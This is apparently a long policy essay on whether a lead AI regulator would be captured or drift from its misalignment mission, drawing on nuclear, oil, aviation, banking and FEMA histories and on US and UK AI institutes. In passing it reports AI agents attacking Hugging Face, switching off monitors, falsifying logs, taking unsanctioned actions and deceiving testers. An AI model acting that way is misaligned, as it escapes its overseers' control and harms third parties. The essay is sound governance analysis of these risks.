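Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, thinks AI companies are only part of the capture problem. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he doubts that they would lead the lobbying, since technology companies have seldom sought regulation to keep out competitors in recent decades. He worries more about groups whose work AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. A central regulator with power over general-purpose models would give all of them one place to press for delays or restrictions. They might, for example, ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

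Ball accepts that these groups have a right to lobby. But he argues that choosing between their jobs and cheaper services is a political decision, which legislators should make openly. With a central regulator, legislators could leave it to officials who are supposed to decide technical questions.

This seems a good argument against a regulator with broad powers over how people use AI. Under ControlAI's application licences, for instance, a lawyers' association could lobby over each legal product. The argument is much weaker against a body that can act only on misalignment in frontier models, because such a body would have no obvious power to require a lawyer's signature on an AI-written contract.

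Sector regulators can be captured too. Doctors already have more influence over health regulators than they would have over an AI agency that also heard from hospitals, software companies and patients. Professions can also lobby legislators directly, and Ball's own example of a rule requiring human review comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate.

Ball also thinks that policing the uses of AI is not enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, he writes, the police would have to pursue each one while the developer might face no consequences. He would instead let the government authorise several private bodies to check developers' safety practices. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

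Ball hopes competition would make these bodies quicker and more inventive than a government monopoly. They could pay for good staff and adopt new technology sooner, and developers might trust them with secrets they would hesitate to give an official.

Ball would reward developers who join with protection from claims over customers' misuse, which would do little for a developer whose own agent broke into another company. The threat of a lawsuit over misalignment would remain, but developers worried mainly about misalignment would have less reason to join. Ball includes alignment research among the practices worth encouraging, so the private bodies could still examine it.

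A more serious difficulty is that developers would choose who checked them, so a strict body might lose members to a lenient one. Ball recognises that this could cause a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with government overseeing the private bodies. The safeguards would have to be strong, because American banking had the same problem before 2008.

### Single regulators that failed

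The Atomic Energy Commission is the usual example of the danger of giving one body two jobs. In 1954, Congress told it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The commission withheld the estimate until 1973, when critics threatened to sue. In 1971, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating core. The commission proposed standards for emergency cooling anyway, and some of its own experts testified at the hearings that they didn't trust the standards.

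Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency.

Reactor manufacturers benefited from having one commission both promote and regulate nuclear power, but this arrangement only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The law already required the commission to promote nuclear power, so the manufacturers didn't need to push it to do so. Splitting promotion and regulation between two agencies made sense whether or not anyone had captured the commission.

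The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict. It leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The service had accepted a response plan from BP that didn't explain how to stop a blowout in deep water and that listed walruses among the Gulf's animals, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). Six years before the explosion, a consultant warned that the device meant to stop a blowout might not work at such depths, but the service required no changes.

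Stories of sex and gifts made the service a symbol of capture. Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time* that the worst of them came from a revenue programme with about 50 employees, not from the safety inspectors. Nine of the 19 accused employees had accepted gifts from the industry, and two of those nine had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

The case for capture rests more on lobbying. Drawing on the national commission's investigation, Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the oil industry's main trade association had fought for years against safety rules that other countries used. This is evidence that the industry tried to keep regulation weak. But Carrigan shows that politicians and voters were pushing the same way. Service officials testified at 22 congressional hearings with a substantial discussion of regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between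 1996 and 2009, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. In a Gallup poll in early 2010, people who put economic growth ahead of the environment led by 15 points, a reversal from 1990. If Congress, the White House and the public all wanted more drilling, it is difficult to say how much of the service's leniency the oil companies caused.

The Federal Aviation Administration's failure is the most relevant to AI, because it shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company to check its own product. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, including on new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible didn't understand what it could now do. Two 737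 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

House committee investigators later described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did this work perceived undue pressure from the company. In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the officials who decided how much training airlines must give. The deception kept the software out of the pilots' manual. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

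This case comes closer to passing the test, since Boeing acted to avoid expensive training. But the agency was partly a victim of deception, and being fooled by a company isn't quite the same as coming to serve it. Better access to Boeing's engineers might have helped with either problem. Anyone who relies on a developer's tests for misalignment has to worry about both the developer's honesty and the model's.

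Aviation also had more than one regulator, because every country can refuse to let a plane fly, but most had relied on the American certificate for the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, the European Union on March 12 and the United States on March 13. European regulators then ran their own review before letting it return. The additional regulators were of little use until they stopped relying on the American regulator's judgment.

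### Lenders that chose their supervisor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could partly choose their federal supervisor by changing the legal form of their business. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, converted its bank into a savings institution. This moved it from the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Fees from the institutions it supervised funded the office, and a single lender, Washington Mutual, paid 12% to 15% of them. The largest institutions could have left if the office had been strict.

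Carpenter and Moss treat this kind of shopping for the weakest supervisor as a form of corrosive capture. They also note that the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Comptroller ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the lenders they supervised. Having many regulators didn't protect borrowers, because two federal regulators used their authority to exclude the states.

Countrywide's move can't have caused its worst loans, since it had already made most of them under its previous supervisors. The insurer AIG is better evidence. It owned a small savings bank, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision responsible for overseeing the whole group. One of AIG's units had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage investments, and in September 2008 the government had to rescue the company with an initial loan of $85 billion. The office's acting head told the Senate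 in 2009 that the office shared responsibility. It was the only body with a duty to look at all of AIG, so this was also a failure of a single regulator that lacked the expertise for the job. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

State-chartered banks in the United States are typically examined by state and federal officials in a fixed rotation, so a bank can't choose who examines it next. This let Sumit Agarwal and colleagues separate the effect of a lenient regulator from differences between banks. They found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The federal examinations were valuable because state examiners couldn't prevent them.

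Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort in which each regulator holds only part of the information about a company. None of them knows enough to do it a large favour, so the company has to strike several corrupt bargains instead of one. But the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complicated fields such as finance, even honest regulators defer to companies because they don't understand the business well enough. Dividing regulators into smaller bodies could make this worse.

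McCarty's account seems to fit AI regulators in 2026 better. Companies don't need to bribe officials who can't tell whether a model is hiding something. If Britain's 13 regulators with AI remits have two or three specialists each, they will ask developers less informed questions than a single laboratory with 30 specialists would.

Sector regulators avoid the thrift system's mistake of letting firms choose their regulator, because a hospital can't ask the bank supervisor to inspect it instead. That danger is greater where developers hire their own inspectors, as they would under Ball's plan and the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers.

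### A regulator that may have been too cautious

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, faces the opposite accusation. Critics say it has made approval so slow and expensive that companies stopped building nuclear plants. No American reactor went from first application to commercial operation under the commission until July 2023, when one did so at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

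Reviews are expensive. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design and application. The commission charges applicants by the hour for its staff's time, so longer reviews cost more. Its officials also face lopsided incentives, since the public would blame them for an accident but would hardly notice a plant that nobody built.

The timing doesn't fit the accusation very well, however. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The first of those orders date from the last year of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was supposed to promote the industry. Electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects hard to finance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 new reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018, but by 2026 utilities had finished only the two at Vogtle.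 They never started building most of the others, largely because natural gas was cheaper. In the accusation's favour, decades of strict rules were probably partly why reactors couldn't compete.

The same commission has also been too lenient. In 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down early for an inspection, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the owner's finances.

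Anti-nuclear groups did use the commission's hearings to slow projects down, as one would expect from Ball's argument. But calling this capture would require evidence that these groups caused the strictness, rather than the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 or the officials' own fear of blame. A misalignment regulator would have similar incentives, because its head would have to answer for an escaped model but probably not for a useful one that arrived a year late. Congress can correct these incentives in the statute. In 2024, it told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

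### Executives who ask for regulation

The American argument about AI and capture mostly concerns Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. On November 30 he set out principles for legislation. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from Hot Air, a partisan blog that opposes him, lists the main ones. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would have to test models for risks including loss of control, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei also wants a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

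In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported a slowdown the following September, Sacks told them to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their companies led the field and that they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission.

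The accusation has a plausible economic basis. An audit costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so it burdens the small one more. Anthropic's market position also gives it a motive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Some critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says it receives some funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

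These ties are a reason to have more than one evaluator and to let the government choose them. They don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its report on the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to the industry.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks's accusation so far establishes only a motive and an attempt to influence policy. There is no federal regulator to capture yet, and the two sides dispute whether a slowdown would harm the public. Sacks also has a motive, since he is an investor who prefers lighter rules.

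Details of the legislation are better evidence. If Anthropic wanted protection from start-ups, it would want rules that applied to them. The FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by a verifier, so the heaviest costs would fall on Anthropic and its main rivals. ControlAI's licences would start at a much lower threshold and could keep new companies out. Rules that developers of open models can't follow would be another warning sign. Ball notes that a company often can't monitor how people use a model once it has published the weights. A general duty to monitor use would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over Meta, whatever its effect on safety.

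Companies have also lobbied for weaker rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. The Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes policy meetings where the writer asked who was lobbying for a lighter touch and was told each time that it was the largest firms. A lead institution would therefore have to resist some companies that wanted rules to hold back their rivals and others that wanted hardly any rules. Pressure to weaken rules is probably more common. Moss and Carpenter think that efforts to weaken regulation have largely replaced efforts to use it against competitors, at least in the United States.

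Sacks would rather leave the problem to product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union's new liability rules take effect on December 9 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Courts are hard for an industry to capture because they hear many kinds of cases and judges seldom depend on any one company. But they normally act after someone has been harmed, which is little help if the harm is irreversible.

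### Which defences work

**A separate budget.** A regulator that depends on yearly appropriations can run short of money even when legislators support its work. Ball's example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which Congress has underfunded even though both parties favour it. After investigating the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Chemical Safety Board (2016) identified poor funding for staff and a lack of technical competence as weaknesses of the offshore regulator.

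Fees from companies can fill the gap, but the Office of Thrift Supervision shows the danger of relying on them when companies can switch regulators. Requiring every frontier developer to pay the same body avoids that problem. Fees may also come with conditions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration in return for deadlines on its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Josh Gottheimer's bill, which limits government reviews to 60 days, could create a similar risk.

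*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports Carrigan's finding that American agencies with other duties besides regulation perform worse on average. He doubts that splitting these agencies solves the problem, because the separate agencies still have to coordinate their work. When the government divided the Minerals Management Service after the spill, its staff went on working together much as before. It is easier to leave promoting the industry out of a new AI regulator's duties than to remove it later.

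**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from working for the companies they regulated, usually for a year or two. In a 2011 study of American utility commissioners, Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that those in states with such laws were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. For AI, the loss of expertise could outweigh the benefit, because few people can test a frontier model and most of them will want to work in the industry again. A narrower rule might deter fewer of them, for example one that barred inspectors only from joining a company whose models they had examined in the past year.

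Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that American legislators in the early twentieth century were more likely to change how they voted on an issue after journalists exposed a scandal about it. Publicity also affects companies directly. The economist Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that a single press release about a workplace safety penalty improved compliance at nearby firms as much as 210 inspections would have.

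But public attention doesn't last. The New York Times and The Washington Post published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August, according to Carrigan, coverage had fallen most of the way back. Congress held 13 hearings on regulation with Minerals Management Service officials or their successors in 2010 and three in 2012. A duty to publish findings on a fixed schedule would keep some information coming after press coverage fell. The FRONTIER Act's anonymised totals would be of little use for this.

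**Expertise inside government.** The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that American public health agencies were more independent of the industries they oversaw than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. He attributes this partly to the health agencies' own scientific staff. Comparing a few agencies can't prove that in-house expertise makes them more independent, since gun dealers and food companies differ in many other ways. But the Boeing case supports the idea, because the company's pilots would have found it much harder to mislead officials who understood the software themselves.

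## Would a lead institution keep misalignment as its mission?

A regulator can stay independent of the companies it oversees and still stop doing the job it was created for. Its head decides every year what the staff will work on, and may choose subjects that are easier to explain to a legislature than misalignment.

### Why misuse is the easier subject

Suppose a new AI regulator has 100 testers. Half look for models that would help criminals, and half look for models that hide their aims. After a year, the first group can show ministers a list of jailbreaks developers have fixed, and perhaps a plot the police stopped with its help. Police and intelligence agencies will defend its budget because they use its results. The second group may have found some odd behaviour with several possible explanations. If its work prevented a disaster, nobody can show that it did. When money is short, the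 head of the regulator will be tempted to move a few testers from the second group to the first, and each move will look reasonable.

The law professor Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with several goals will systematically neglect those that are hard to measure, especially when they conflict with goals that are easy to measure. The idea comes partly from the economics of employment, in which workers put less effort into whatever their boss can't measure. The US Forest Service, for example, could measure its timber sales much more easily than the health of a forest's wildlife.

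Biber thought that giving each goal its own agency was an incomplete answer, because the agencies can ignore each other's goals. Another option is to have one agency comment on another's decisions or regulate it.

Moving staff from misalignment to misuse isn't always a mistake, since criminals with a capable hacking model may be the more urgent danger in a given year. The pressure to do so weakened somewhat in 2026. Misalignment had few identifiable victims before then, but they now include Hugging Face and the Australian government.

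### The American testing centre

The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A presidential order a few days earlier had listed models evading human control through deception among the dangers of powerful AI. In May 2024 the institute set itself three broad goals, all of which left room for work on misalignment: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safe practices, and supporting cooperation on the subject.

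The institute was already putting misuse first, though. Its first draft guidance for developers, in July 2024, was about managing misuse. That November it set up a task force of federal agencies on AI's risks to national security. Late that year, it and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly for skills in biology, hacking and software development. A model would need some of those skills to escape its developer's control, but testing for them doesn't reveal whether it would try.

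President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The focus on demonstrable risks puts misalignment at a disadvantage. A tester can show that a model is able to write an attack on a power company by asking it to write one. Showing that the model would launch the attack unasked is much harder before it has done so.

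In autumn 2026 the centre became CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The first renaming came with a real change in the centre's stated tasks, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives nearly the same list as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". Loss of control is not among the tasks, which are to arrange voluntary testing, compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

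| Name | Stated purpose | Heads and publications |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | The science and practice of AI safety | Published draft guidance on misuse and joint tests with Britain |
| CAISI, from June 2025 | Voluntary standards, "demonstrable" security risks, competition with other countries | Lost two directors in 2026, and officials told it to stop publishing assessments |
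| CAISSI, from autumn 2026 | Nearly the same as CAISI | No permanent director, but joint guidance on agents that act without instructions |

The centre also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the third testing chief to leave in about a year according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who led the centre's work on AI safety, left at about the same time. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

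In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. CAISI did publish its next assessment in July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a Chinese model. But Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

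Secrecy makes it harder to detect an institution drifting from its mission. While the centre published its assessments, outsiders could count how many examined a model's aims and how many examined its usefulness to criminals. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. He was worried about consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, but a security agency could neglect misalignment in the same way, and the public would know even less about it.

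The centre is also moving closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

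It certainly needs both. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. The centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models a few days before June's export controls took the model offline, but the test results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

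Biber's theory explains only part of this history. The centre's work changed because a new administration rewrote the staff's tasks and removed their leaders, not because the staff slowly lost interest in a problem that was hard to measure. No law prevented this, because Congress had never written the centre's duties into statute. The case is a strong warning against creating a lead institution without legislation, but weaker evidence about an independent commission with a mission set by law, which a president could not redirect so easily.

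### Guidance after the summer's breaches

In October CAISSI returned to something very close to misalignment. With the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The paper defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that get around the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The agents' attack on Hugging Face would fit that definition.

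The definition covers more than hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the document's other examples, which include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders, and unauthorised control of physical machinery. The definition also covers near misses. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for instance by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads.

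That exclusion separates misalignment from misuse more clearly than most of the bills before Congress do, but it creates a practical problem. A company can't be sure it has had a control incident until it knows whether an outsider manipulated its agent. Finding out can take weeks, as it did for Anthropic, and a company that doesn't want to notify the government could delay.

NIST, NSA and CISA also approach the subject as cybersecurity specialists would. Their ten practices deal with containing agents, monitoring them, keeping evidence, shutting them down and telling those affected. None of the ten headings is about finding out how an agent acquired a wrong aim or training it differently. A company could follow all ten practices, restore its containment and restart the same model.

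Still, this guidance came three months after the Hugging Face attack, from a small centre that has no permanent director and whose official tasks don't mention loss of control. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for a possible new part of NIST's main incident guide, covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, and for a group of companies to discuss how to monitor and contain agents. NIST held the workshop behind these plans in May, before the attack. The centre's attention to misalignment seems to rise and fall with events and with the interests of the officials above it. That is better than a steady decline, but a lead institution should look for misalignment even in years when it isn't in the news.

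### Britain's renamed institute

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, but he described the threat as people who would use AI against the country, which is misuse rather than misalignment. The government added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

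UK AISI kept working on loss of control after the renaming. Three of the roughly nine research areas in its May 2025 agenda were autonomous systems, control (keeping a model safe even if its aims are wrong) and alignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million from the government and partners and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The July 2026 test that found 19 unsanctioned actions was part of the same work.

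A third of the headings may not mean a third of the money or staff. The institute does not appear to publish its spending by risk, and the Alignment Project's funds include other organisations' money and cover several years. People outside government can tell that loss of control remains a substantial part of the work, but not whether its share has grown or shrunk since 2025. If the institute published that share each year, drift would be much easier to see.

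Like its American counterpart, UK AISI has no founding statute and no regulatory powers, so legal status can't explain why the two developed so differently. Money and political support probably explain more. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. It also reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister, and that a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025.

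These ties to the security services could pull the institute towards working on misuse in the long run, but so far they have coincided with more work on alignment. Supporters in the security services may have protected the institute's whole budget, including parts they would not have chosen to fund. That would be hard to prove, because nobody knows what would have happened if the institute had kept "safety" in its name.

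### Hurricanes in a department built for terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was an independent agency until March 2003, when the Bush administration moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security. Congress had created the department in response to the September 11 attacks, and the law listed preventing terrorism first among its missions. The same law barred the department from letting functions unrelated to homeland security diminish without a specific act of Congress, so FEMA's work on floods and hurricanes had some legal protection from the start.

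In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that almost three-quarters of the Department of Homeland Security's grant money for emergency services that year went to programmes focused on terrorism. Of the 15 disasters that officials used for national planning, 12 were terrorist attacks. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans the following month and killed more than 1,000 people.

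The Senate's main inquiry, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), found that FEMA had too few experienced staff and was not ready for a catastrophe. In July 2004, officials had rehearsed for a very similar storm in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. Investigators heard that a follow-up planning session was delayed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. The report recommended that Congress abolish FEMA and build a stronger agency within the same department.

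The poor response to Hurricane Katrina had other causes besides FEMA's terrorism mission. A House inquiry, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), blamed officials at every level of government, including the state and the city. FEMA had also neglected natural disasters when it was independent. In the 1980s it put much of its effort into planning for nuclear war, and it responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992. President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt as director in 1993, and the agency recovered under Witt, who made natural disasters its priority again. FEMA's director and the president's interest in natural disasters seem to have mattered at least as much as the agency's place in government.

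FEMA also coped reasonably well when four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, a year after the move. The neglect became obvious only in a much larger disaster. An AI regulator could similarly handle small incidents competently for years while its ability to deal with a serious loss of control deteriorated.

Congress kept FEMA in the department but passed a law in October 2006 to protect it. The law bars the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without legislation and requires its administrator to have experience in emergency management. But for part of 2025, the second Trump administration had FEMA run by David Richardson, who had no background in emergency management. The requirement did not keep him out because he was an acting head. A law setting qualifications for the director of an AI regulator would need to cover acting directors too to prevent this.

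### What two bills would have an office look for

A legislature can make mission drift less likely by naming the risk in the law. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S.5616), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 would give the existing testing centre a legal basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The table uses the June 22 text of the House bill, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

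| | S.5616 (2024) | H.R. 9363 (June 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Names misalignment or loss of control | No | No |
| Risks it names | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Misuse, and risks to national and economic security |
| Where misalignment could come in | Studies of "unforeseen challenges", at least every two years | Standards for reliability, and any other action the director thinks necessary |
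| Power over developers | Could prohibit a release | None |
| What outsiders would see | Yearly report to Congress with statistics on reviews | Assessments, if the director chooses to publish them |

The Senate bill leaves misalignment off its list of risks and forbids the office to require tests for any risk not on the list. It also measures danger against what a person could do without the model, so the tests would show how much a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. A hacking test might still reveal that a model was capable of escaping. But if a model deceived its testers throughout the review and gave no dangerous help, the office would have no grounds to stop its release.

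The limit was meant to keep the office narrow, so that it would not hold back American companies or keep new ones out, and a short list of familiar weapons was easier for both parties to accept. The limit would have protected the office's misuse mission from any future director who thought misalignment was more important.

The House bill is looser, so whether the centre worked on misalignment would depend on its director. A director who cared about it could study it under the headings of reliability or interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The next director could drop the subject without breaking the law. The centre would have $20 million a year, and its legal basis would expire after five years.

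The same bill has a less obvious problem. To encourage companies to cooperate, it bars federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gives the centre to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer's own records, shared with the centre, showed that its agents had been switching off their monitors, the centre could not order a repair because the bill gives it no regulatory authority. A regulator with that authority could not use the records to order one either. This rule would make it hard to follow Biber's suggestion that an outside agency should check the first one.

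Neither omission was unavoidable, since the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both name loss of control.

### Sector regulators never had the mission

Supporters of a lead institution respond to the worry that it would drift from its mission by arguing that bank and medicines regulators never had misalignment as a mission in the first place. Despite political interference and very little money, CAISSI still helped write a definition of control incidents. It is hard to imagine a hospital inspectorate doing that, or having the staff to try.

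Biber's argument strengthens this reply. The Financial Conduct Authority already has to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition. If Parliament added misalignment to that list, the authority's staff would understand it less well than their other goals and find it harder to measure. They would probably neglect it from the first year, with no scandal or change of government to draw attention to the neglect.

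But a sector regulator can deal with misalignment without having it as a mission. The Financial Conduct Authority could act on the agent's falsified logs whatever their cause, and it will still care about false records whoever is in power. This protection only covers harm that is visible in the regulator's sector. If an agent behaves well in the bank while hiding an aim that would matter elsewhere, the bank's regulator has nothing to investigate.

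A lead institution that has drifted from its mission can also worsen Ting's problem of agencies leaving work to one another. Legislators and other agencies may stop checking for misalignment because they assume an office with "AI safety" or "AI security" in its title is already checking, even if that office tests only for weapons and hacking risks.

The best protection against this neglect is to make work on misalignment easier to measure. A law could require the institution to report each year how many staff worked on misalignment, how many models they examined for it and what they found, separately from its work on misuse. Managers might respond by examining many models badly, which is a risk with any reported figure. But if the number of misalignment staff fell from 50 to five, the legislature would see it and could at least ask why.

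A body that dealt only with misalignment would have no misuse work to drift towards. But it would also have no police force or intelligence agency to defend its budget, and a finance ministry might see little reason to keep it in a year with few incidents.
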